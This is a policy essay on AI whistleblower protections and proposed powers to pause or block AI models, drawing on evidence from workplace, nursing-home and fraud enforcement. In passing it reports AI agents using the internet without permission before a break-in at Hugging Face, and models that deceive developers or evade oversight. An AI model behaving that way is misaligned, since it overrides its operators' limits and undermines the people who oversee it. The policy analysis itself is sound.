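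The usefulness of complaints also depends on who makes them. Maniloff and Kaffine studied oil and gas wells in Colorado and found that inspections prompted by citizens' complaints were just as likely to lead to regulatory action as scheduled ones. Citizens were good at noticing smells and noise but worse at spotting technical violations. Members of the public can't observe whether an AI company has skipped a safety test, so nearly all the useful complaints about its models will have to come from staff, contractors or other experts.

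Regulators in Colorado also tended to treat each complaint as an isolated case, and did not inspect the firm's other wells more often. If AI regulators did the same, they would waste much of the value of a report about an AI company, because a team that skipped one test may well have skipped others.

There is much less evidence on whether inspections prompted by complaints reduce later injuries. In a study of Pennsylvania manufacturers, Haviland and colleagues (2012) found that injuries fell by 19 to 24 percent a year in the two years after an inspection that imposed a penalty. They also looked separately at complaint inspections. *New Study Finds OSHA Inspections Reduce Injury Rates, May Be Flawed* (2012), a summary by the safety-sign seller SmartSign, reports that injuries did not change significantly after those inspections. The summary is muddled on this point, and the Labor Department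 rated the study's causal evidence "low". The study could also have missed a real benefit, since even the random inspections cut injuries by only about a tenth.

Penalties may partly explain why some inspections work and others don't. An older study of factories, *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, reported that injuries fell 22 percent in the few years after an inspection with a penalty, while inspections without one had no apparent effect. Inspectors usually penalise the worst factories, which have the most room to improve, so the penalties may have caused less of the fall than these results suggest.

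### What happens when workers stop complaining

The best evidence that complaints prevent harm comes from Secure Communities, a programme that gave some workers a new reason not to complain. Counties across the United States joined it between 2008 and 2013, and it required local agencies to share arrested people's fingerprints with the immigration authorities. This raised the risk of deportation, and many Hispanic workers who were legal residents themselves worried about relatives or friends.

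Grittner and Johnson's *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (2020) uses the programme's different starting dates to compare counties, industries and years. It estimates that the programme reduced safety complaints by at least 18 percent where all workers were Hispanic, relative to where none were. On the same comparison, injuries rose by at least 16 percent, and perhaps by as much as 30 percent.

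The usual selection problem is much smaller here, because counties did not join an immigration programme in response to dangerous workplaces. Violations of safety rules also increased, which suggests that employers became more careless once they expected fewer complaints. Both effects disappeared where a union represented the workers and could help them complain anonymously. The recession, or something else, could have affected Hispanic workplaces at the same time, but the results held up after adjustment for the recession's severity. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021), a later version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

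An employer that expects someone to report a hazard may fix it first, so this kind of prevention does not require an authority to act before a deadline. Whistleblower protection could therefore reduce AI risk even in a year with no reports, and a fall in reports could be a bad sign.

However, the threat has to be credible. Grittner and Johnson report that a complaint to OSHA nearly always leads to an inspection, but SB 53 does not require anyone to follow up on an employee's report. An AI company has much less reason to worry about these reports if it expects the Attorney General's office to leave them unread.

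### Private complaints and public ones

*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports a large experiment in China on the effect of complaints that give regulators no new information. The government continuously monitors emissions from 24,620 major polluting plants, and regulators can see the data in real time. For eight months, volunteers working with the researchers complained about plants that had exceeded their limits. The researchers randomly chose which plants the volunteers would complain about, and whether they would complain privately to the regulator or the company, or publicly on the social media platform Weibo.

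Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60 percent compared with plants that received none, while private complaints with essentially the same wording reduced them by about 25 percent. Adding ten "likes" and "shares" to a public complaint raised the chance that officials would visit the plant by nearly 65 percent. Plants that received no complaints did not pollute more as a result, so officials had not just shifted their attention from one plant to another.

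The experiment is good evidence that officials who already have the facts may still fail to act until someone complains, and that publicity makes them try harder. The 2024 complaints about Microsoft and OpenAI are consistent with this, since press attention seems to have achieved more than the agencies did. SB 53 does not expressly protect reports to the press, so it favours private complaints, which did less than public ones in China.

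Chinese local officials have particular reasons to fear public anger, so the effect of publicity may be smaller elsewhere. A confidential report from an AI employee could also be more effective than the private complaints in the experiment, because it would give the authority new information.

### Deadlines for urgent complaints

The US has a large record of how quickly officials respond to urgent complaints about nursing homes. State agencies inspect the homes for the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. During the years in the table, a state had two working days to send an inspector if a complaint suggested "immediate jeopardy", the most urgent category, and ten working days for the next category, "high priority". The figures come from two HHS OIG reports, *A Few States Fell Short in Timely Investigation* (2017) and *Trends in Nursing Home Complaints (2016-2018)*.

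| Year | Immediate jeopardy complaints | Share investigated late |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,844 | 7% |
| 2015 | 5,341 | 14% |
| 2016 | 6,039 | 24% |
| 2017 | 5,451 | 18% |
| 2018 | 5,245 | 13% |

In 2015, Tennessee and Georgia were responsible for 654 of the 764 late investigations nationwide. The other states were late in only about 2 percent of cases, so most authorities can evidently meet a two-day deadline nearly all the time. Tennessee and Georgia were short of inspectors, and they began 467 investigations at least 15 days after receiving the complaint.

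Georgia later investigated complaints more promptly, but the improvement was smaller than the figures for its most urgent complaints suggest. It missed the two-day deadline for 783 of 836 of these complaints in 2016 and for only 9 of 133 in 2018. Over the same period, complaints in the slower high-priority category rose from 277 to 991, so the state may have met the deadline partly by putting more complaints in that category. Across both categories, the number of complaints barely changed and the share investigated late fell from 92 to 41 percent.

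Deadlines have also become looser. By May 2023, states had three business days for the most urgent complaints and 15 to 18 for the next category, as Bliss (2023) told Congress on behalf of the inspector general. Some states still miss these deadlines. 3B Media News' *Audit Uncovers Massive Delays in Nursing Home Complaint Investigations* (2025) reported that Tennessee was late in investigating 42 percent of 13,096 complaints about nursing homes and assisted living, in a few cases by more than five years. Stainton's *Auditor finds state nursing home inspections are often delayed* (2026) reported that auditors in New Jersey found more than 80 percent of inspections after complaints were late. One inspection due within three days began after 215. The state had misclassified nearly a quarter of complaints and had eight inspection teams, down from twelve.

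A deadline therefore helps, as it does in mining, but only if the authority has enough staff to meet it and someone who can recognise an urgent complaint. CMS has struggled to enforce the deadlines against the states. HHS OIG's *States Continued To Fall Short in Meeting Required Timeframes* found that ten states missed CMS's standard for high-priority complaints eight years in a row.

Inspectors confirmed about 31 percent of the complaints in the two most serious categories from 2011 to 2015. They confirmed 34 percent of immediate jeopardy complaints and 30 percent of high priority ones, so the urgency officials assigned to a complaint was a poor guide to whether it was true. An unconfirmed complaint is not necessarily false. The inspector general describes a complaint about a resident who had in fact fallen and dislocated a shoulder. Some states would count it as confirmed, while others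 would not because they had too little evidence to cite the home for a violation. Among states with more than 20 serious complaints in 2015, the confirmed share ranged from 4 to 82 percent, which probably reflects differences in counting as well as in honesty or judgement.

If reports about AI models were about as reliable, an authority would confirm roughly one in every three it investigated. Nobody has the data to tell whether AI employees' reports would be confirmed more often, since employees can often attach logs, or less often, since the evidence is harder to interpret.

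These figures measure when an inspector arrived, not how many residents were spared harm. States' job also includes checking whether homes have fixed the problems inspectors cited, and HHS OIG (2022) noted earlier findings that states did not always do so. The North Carolina State Auditor's *Oversight of Nursing Homes* made the same criticism of that state.

### Finding and punishing fraud

The statistical evidence that whistleblowers help expose wrongdoing is strongest in finance, but the harm has usually begun by the time researchers can count it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who revealed each one. Employees revealed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government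 recovers, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

That is good evidence that insiders notice what official overseers miss, and it suggests that rewards encourage insiders to speak. The sample contains only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

Whistleblowers seem to lead to heavier punishment once a case reaches the authorities. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined government records of employees' allegations with all US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher fines for companies and employees and longer prison sentences for executives. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, an earlier draft covered 1,133 companies from 1978 to 2012, of which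 145 had at least one whistleblower. The trade publication Compliance Week reported that the draft estimated penalties to be 30 percent higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long.

The findings on speed are less clear. In the published paper, Call and colleagues report that regulators begin enforcement proceedings sooner when a whistleblower is involved. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, an earlier draft found that whistleblowers prolonged investigation and enforcement by an average of ten months, perhaps because they gave officials more to investigate. Officials could both start earlier and take longer to finish, or the analysis may have changed between versions. For a safety tester with three weeks until a release, an earlier start would help, and a ten-month extension would affect only the eventual penalty.

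Whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties anyway. The researchers controlled for factors such as the number and type of violations, but they could not assign whistleblowers to cases at random. Every case in the sample had led to enforcement, so the study does not cover allegations that officials ignored.

Two other studies come closer to prevention. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde 2017) found that, for at least two years after an employee's allegation, companies misreported less and avoided tax less aggressively than similar companies without an allegation. This prevents repeat misconduct, but not the conduct the employee reported. Part of the change could also be a natural recovery from an unusually bad period, which is also why factories tend to improve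 after a complaint.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines more than a million reports that employees made through their companies' own hotlines. Companies whose employees used the hotlines more later had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This is probably because managers heard of problems early enough to fix them, although well-run companies may simply be better at both listening to employees and obeying the law. Lawsuits and fines are also imperfect measures of harm, because a company can avoid them by hiding its problems.

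The result suggests that a large number of internal reports is a healthy sign. If an AI company's quarterly summary to its directors lists no reports, the company may have no problems, or employees may not trust the reporting channel.

### From common harms to rare ones

These studies work because injuries, pollution and false accounts are common. The recent *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* covers 31 publications on inspections in Europe and North America. Most count injuries, while others use measures such as sick leave and compensation claims. None of the studies discussed here measures the prevention of a rare catastrophe.

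There are also too few AI developers for this kind of research. The Californian estimate, based on 409 pairs of workplaces, had a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in either direction. With five pairs of AI companies and equally variable results, the margin would be about nine times as wide, or about 70 points, which is too wide to distinguish a large benefit from none.

Waiting for more data would not help much in determining whether protected disclosures prevent catastrophes. Suppose that five companies each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that protected disclosures halve that chance. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 78 percent with the disclosures and 61 percent without them. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that disclosures worked, and one catastrophe would not prove that they had failed.

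The estimates of how much inspections help also cover periods in which little else changed. Johnson and colleagues counted injuries over five years, and a factory may use the same machinery for longer than that. An AI company may replace its leading model within three months, so an inspection has a lasting effect only if it changes the company's practices, such as how it isolates its tests or secures its model weights.

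Some AI failures, such as the losses of control OpenAI reported to California, happen often enough that regulators could check whether they became rarer after an inspection or a change in the law. Better isolation would probably reduce both minor and serious escapes. But a model that deceived its developer might cause no minor incidents, so its record would look the same as a safe model's.

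## Proposed powers to act sooner and the objections to them

Because the data cannot settle whether a power to stop AI models would prevent a catastrophe, the case for creating one depends largely on an economic argument. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared two ways of making companies careful. Under liability, a company pays for harm after causing it. Under regulation, it has to follow safety rules whether or not any harm occurs. According to Shavell, the better choice depends on four things:

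- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

### Rules before harm or damages after it

The best argument for liability is that a company can understand its product better than any official. If it expects to pay for accidents, it can use that knowledge to choose sensible precautions, while an official might require the wrong ones. AI developers clearly know more about their models than regulators do, but protected disclosures narrow that gap. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI, calls whistleblower laws "essentially an information-gathering authority". Officials also know some things that companies don't, such as classified intelligence about who is trying to build a biological weapon.

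Companies' limited ability to pay damages favours safety rules over liability after harm. Suppose a safeguard costs $150 million and cuts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But a company that could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt would save only $100 million in expected damages, so it has a financial reason to skip the safeguard.

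A company may also pay nothing. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and the only defendant they can identify may be a thief who copied the weights. Companies have few duties to reveal the evidence. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that finds alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to make it public. If victims have only an even chance of winning, the expected saving from the safeguard falls to $50 million.

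Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm, while inspectors have to check every company. The saving is small for frontier AI, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

Shavell's conditions therefore make a strong case for some safety rules for catastrophic risks, although companies' superior knowledge is a reason to write them carefully. Shavell also concluded that the best policy often combines rules with liability, and Congress is considering both. On 7 October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The same day, Senator Maria Cantwell published principles for addressing catastrophic risks through legislation and executive action (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell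 Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)).

Even if rules are justified, whether an official should be able to block a particular model depends on how good the official's information is and how serious the official's mistakes would be.

### Getting a report to someone who can use it

The least demanding proposals concern the people who receive reports. Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote *AI Whistleblowing Law* on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, and a partner think tank. The paper recommends, as best practice, that every agency that receives AI disclosures have technical experts on its staff or within easy reach. It also recommends that agencies accept anonymous reports, investigate to clear deadlines, and publish how many reports they receive, what comes of them and how long they take. These figures would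 let outsiders judge whether California's system works.

Ganz and Koch point to the EU's deadlines of seven days and three months. They argue that without deadlines, employees tend to assume nobody will act, which is the main reason people stay silent. But those deadlines are too long to help the safety tester. A better rule would base the deadline on the date of the feared event, roughly as regulators of mines and nursing homes do when they put urgent complaints first.

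LawAI recommends a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated government office, so that employees know where to go and their reports reach people equipped to understand them. The guide, written before SB 53 passed, suggested using the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The original FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would have had a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security receive companies' incident reports, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

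The time employees take to come forward also matters. Sayidali and colleagues note that the pending federal whistleblower bills make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable only once an employee has spoken and the company tries to use it. An employee who has yet to speak may not know that the agreement can't be enforced. An SEC rule prohibits companies from even imposing agreements that would silence whistleblowers, and they want the same for AI. If such a rule saved an employee a week of consulting lawyers, it would help the tester as much as cutting a week from the investigation.

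None of this gives anyone the power to stop a model. Ganz and Koch themselves write that having an agency able to act on reports is as important as protecting the people who make them.

### Stop powers in the bills

The table gives the main proposals and their status in early December 2026. Bills still pending in Congress will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

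| Proposal | Power over models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | A court could forbid unsafe use or release | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing | In a Senate committee since 29 September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
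| FRONTIER Act | The revised version would let the government block dangerous models | Original in House committees since 23 July 2026; revised version published |
| Senate "duty of care" proposal | The government could block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on superintelligence, a pause on advanced development, then federal approval before release | Announced on 23 September 2026 |
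| SAFE AI Act | Emergency halt orders, and a power to block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | No release without a licence | Introduced in the Senate |

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* came closest to becoming law. Section 22603(c) would have barred developers from releasing a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from using such a model internally, except for training, "reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance. Section 22606 would have let the Attorney General sue for "injunctive or declaratory relief". An earlier draft specified that courts could order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

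The bill would have helped the safety tester in two ways. It would have required developers to assess, before wide internal use, whether a model could cause critical harm, so a company could not have avoided the duty by deleting a test from its own framework. It also expressly allowed injunctions, so the company could not have argued, as it might under SB 53, that the Legislature had left them out on purpose.

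SB 1047 also gave developers 72 hours to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if no such harm had yet occurred. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), includes incidents in which a model increases that risk by "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". OpenAI's agents first used the internet without permission on 26 May 2026. Under this rule, the Attorney General might have learned of this by 29 May, 43 days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI could have argued that the episode did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and its staff may not have recognised it as an incident.

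SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, including its training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost regardless of how people used them. SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, according to a California Assembly analysis. In November 2026, California published recommendations for state-set safety standards and emergency powers, so some of the vetoed ideas may return.

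The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), uses the threat of a ban to obtain information. The Energy Department would test advanced models, and developers would have to hand over code, training data or weights on request. Nobody could "deploy" a model without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. If the tester went to the Energy Department, the department could ask for the logs, and the company could not lawfully release the model while refusing to provide them. But the bill defines deployment as giving access to outsiders, so it would not restrict internal use. It also would not bar the release of a model that has failed the government's tests. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists no action after the bill's referral to committee.

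The Senate's proposed "duty of care" would address dangerous models directly. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers would have to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send auditors to test products, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under that duty, an employee who showed that a company had ignored a known danger would be reporting a violation.

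How quickly the government could act under this proposal depends on the courts' role, which the negotiators had not settled. If the government had to win a court case before blocking a release, the company could release the model in the meantime, but if the government could block the release first, the company would have to sue and wait for the outcome. The negotiators also wanted to stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, which could take away some of California's current authority.

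Some bills would make companies report problems before anyone is harmed. Merken and Scarcella describe one that would require reports of dangerous model behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Under the original FRONTIER Act, theft of model weights and loss of control would have been reportable even if no one was killed or injured, whereas SB 53 requires a death or injury. With such rules, officials could learn of an incident before anyone was hurt, and an employee who knew the company had concealed one could report a clear violation.

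The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). An order to suspend a model achieves little if the company does not know how to do so without also disabling a hospital's software.

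*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most recent bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before any advanced model's release.

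Under an ordinary stop power, a company can release a model on schedule unless the authority intervenes first. Under MONITOR's licensing scheme, the company could not release the model until the authority approved it, so a backlog would delay the release instead of exposing the public. An employee's report could inform the decision as long as it arrived before the approval. However, licensing would not prevent someone from stealing the model in the meantime, or the company from using it internally.

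The SAFE AI Act goes further and would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. Its sponsors also promise "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept to its recent average of 72 days between Mythos models, it would release about seven more in that time. Until the evaluators arrived, officials would still depend heavily on insiders to tell them when to use the emergency power.

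The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most drastic proposal. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules and a process for reviewing models, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The summary's definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", so a company and the agency would very likely argue over whether some current models already qualify. But the agency would monitor models throughout their development, so an employee could warn it about a training run while an order could still prevent all later harm.

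None of these bills is close to becoming law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the ban unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January, but President Donald Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate. Of the three newest bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a sponsor from each party. The U.S. Congress' *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, an earlier bill that would have placed the office in the Commerce Department, lapsed with the previous Congress.

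### A short hold on release

A narrower power might be easier to enact and would suit protected disclosures well. After a credible report, an authority could postpone a release for a fixed number of days while it checked the facts. The order would lapse unless a judge extended it. The following design is illustrative and is not taken from any bill.

To count as credible, a report would have to describe a specific fault that investigators could check, include some evidence, and name a release or other irreversible step due soon. The authority could on its own impose one hold of up to 14 days. The company could challenge the hold at once, and a judge would have to rule within five days. In this version of the tester's case, the report arrives three days before the release.

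| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The report reaches a specialist on duty |
| 1 | The specialist questions the tester and asks the company for the test logs |
| 2 | The company cannot show that it ran the test, and the authority orders a 14-day hold; the company starts the test |
| 3 | The planned release date passes |
| 7 | Last day for a judge to rule on a challenge |
| 9 | The test finishes |
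| 10 | If investigators find no danger, the hold ends and the company releases the model, seven days late |
| 16 | Otherwise, the hold expires unless a judge has extended it |

The authority responds in two days, compared with 45 in the earlier illustration of an ordinary legal process. Most of the time is saved because the authority stops the release first and completes its investigation afterwards, so it needs only enough evidence to justify a short delay. If the tester had reported 21 days before the release, the authority could have finished the same steps with 11 days to spare and would not have needed the hold.

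A regulator could also use the same power to suspend a single dangerous activity. If someone had reported OpenAI's agents on 26 May, a regulator that responded in two days could have suspended the company's hacking tests 44 days before the break-in. Staff would have lost some time while engineers checked the tests' isolation, but customers would not have noticed the suspension.

A hold is much less suitable for a report that a model is secretly undermining its developer's research. The authority probably could not determine within two weeks whether the report was true, and would face pressure either to lift the hold or to keep extending it.

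### Wrongful stops

Some holds will be mistakes. Officials may misread a log, and an employee may be wrong or have a grudge. These mistakes can hurt customers as well as the company, since a delayed model may be better than existing ones at finding software flaws or helping doctors.

A rough calculation shows when a hold is still worthwhile. Suppose a company has $10 billion in yearly revenue and the new model accounts for a tenth of it. A week's delay costs at most about $19 million in sales, many of which the company will make later. For a feared harm of $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for property damage, the hold is worthwhile if it has at least a 2 percent chance of preventing that harm. If only one report in three is accurate, as in the nursing home data, a hold based on an accurate report needs about a 6 percent chance of preventing the harm.

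Many skipped tests would not meet that standard, because most untested models would turn out to be harmless. The calculation also omits customers' losses. But the worst harms would cost far more than $1 billion. An authority should therefore impose holds when tests for the most serious dangers are missing, not for every breach of a framework.

Holding a model before release is also less disruptive than restricting it afterward, because no one depends on it yet. The export order of June 2026 cut off people who were already using Anthropic's models. To discourage abuse, the law could require a judge's approval for a second hold on the same model and deny protection to employees who knowingly lie.

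### Officials who do not understand the technology

Critics can fairly say that few officials are able to judge a frontier model. Ganz and Koch agree that employees are much better placed than regulators to detect its risks. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, adds that the recent emergency proposals assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe but do not settle what evidence should trigger a shutdown.

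The usual reply is to hire experts, and the SAFE AI Act would even place them inside companies. This would help, though evaluators who spend years at a company may come to adopt its views. MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead rely on independent verification organisations. These could bring in specialists whom the government cannot afford, but if companies choose and pay the organisations, they may prefer lenient ones.

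Another answer is to give officials easier questions to decide. They may be unable to judge whether a model is dangerous, but they can usually establish whether a company ran a test or switched off its monitoring. SB 1047 would have required developers to write their safety commitments objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developers had followed them. Such a rule might have prevented the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over what OpenAI's framework meant. But it would leave officials poorly equipped for dangers that nobody had thought to write a commitment about, and insiders' judgement matters most for those dangers.

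### Hearings and free speech

A company would probably argue that the government cannot stop its business before a hearing. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A law on surface coal mines, separate from the Mine Act, required inspectors to order an immediate halt when a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. Mine operators said this denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. The Court held that officials may act before a hearing in an emergency. It noted that the law gave inspectors specific standards and let operators seek prompt review, with a decision on temporary relief within five days.

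That is helpful precedent for a short AI hold, but it does not guarantee that a court would uphold one. The operators challenged the law in general, so the Court did not decide whether any particular order was justified. A mine inspector also sees the site before stopping work, while an AI official might have only documents and an employee's account. Precise criteria, an expiry date and a quick hearing would make an AI law easier to defend. A power to stop any model that an official considered "unsafe" would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

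Free speech is a less settled problem. US courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it occurs, and software can count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that licensing rules for exporting encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued another. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech.

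The government would argue that a hold targets what a model can do, such as help build a weapon, and not any opinion in its output. That argument is stronger for a hosted service or an agent that breaks into computers than for published weights, which researchers may want to study and discuss. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to act within a short fixed time, go to court themselves and prove their case there. A hold on published weights should probably work the same way, which could reduce the legal risk. The authority would file the lawsuit instead of waiting for the company to challenge the order.

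### Trade secrets

Companies worry that disclosures will give away valuable secrets. LawAI takes this concern seriously because a law that protected every disclosure about frontier models would let a company steal a competitor's weights by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing details of a model's dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it.

A secure government channel addresses most of this concern. Since 2016, federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection does not clearly cover disclosures about a danger that breaks no law, so a new AI statute should extend it. The original FRONTIER Act would have created a confidential channel for incident reports and exempted companies' assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, according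 to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department collect model weights, but government computers are also targets for thieves, and every extra copy gives them another chance to steal the weights. Officials don't need a copy to check most reports. They can read the logs on the company's premises and have the company run any missing test while they watch.

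### Losing ground to foreign developers

Senate Majority Leader John Thune told reporters in September that Congress could guard against the gravest AI threats without harming the country's position in the AI race. Whether that is true depends heavily on the power. A seven-day hold is about a tenth of the usual interval between Mythos models, and the company can keep training the next model in the meantime. One or two such holds a year would barely affect a developer's lead. (The same feature limits the safety benefit, because any danger from internal use continues.)

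The objection is much stronger against a national pause, which would let foreign developers catch up while it lasted. Sanders and Casar would seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent this, but neither is certain to work. An American order also cannot stop a foreign company from publishing its models' weights.

Some disclosures would help preserve an American lead in AI. If an employee reports that a model's weights are poorly protected and the company fixes the problem, a foreign government loses its chance to steal years of research. Officials worried about competition should want that report as much as those worried about safety.

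### Prompting the company to act

Some people doubt that reports need a powerful authority behind them, because their main value is getting the company to correct itself. A company can respond to an internal report faster than any regulator could, and internal reports require less proof and reveal no secrets to outsiders. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 and Stubben and Welch's study of company hotlines give this view some support.

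On this view, the most useful reforms are inside companies. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board run the anonymous reporting channel independently of executives and the legal team, and ideally that employees be able to report directly to it. This would help when the executive who receives the warning also wants to release the model on time.

The weakness is that a company can ignore the report or punish the person who made it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in her departure and alleged misconduct, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, and other employees may decide not to risk objecting. A coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) makes a similar complaint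 about voluntary promises of transparency, which "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

Self-correction and stop powers probably work best together. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies fix 60 percent of reported dangers on their own and an authority stops a tenth of the rest in time. Together they prevent 64 percent. If a power to hold releases lets the authority stop half of the rest, the total rises to 80 percent. If companies also fix 75 percent themselves to avoid a hold, it rises to 87.5 percent. A stop power can therefore be valuable even if officials seldom use it, as Grittner and Johnson's study of workplace complaints would suggest.

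Letting a single report delay a release could backfire, because managers may let fewer people see test results or avoid running tests that could produce bad ones. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by requiring developers to assess each model and record the tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. A missing record would then itself be a violation, which an employee could notice and report even without access to the results.
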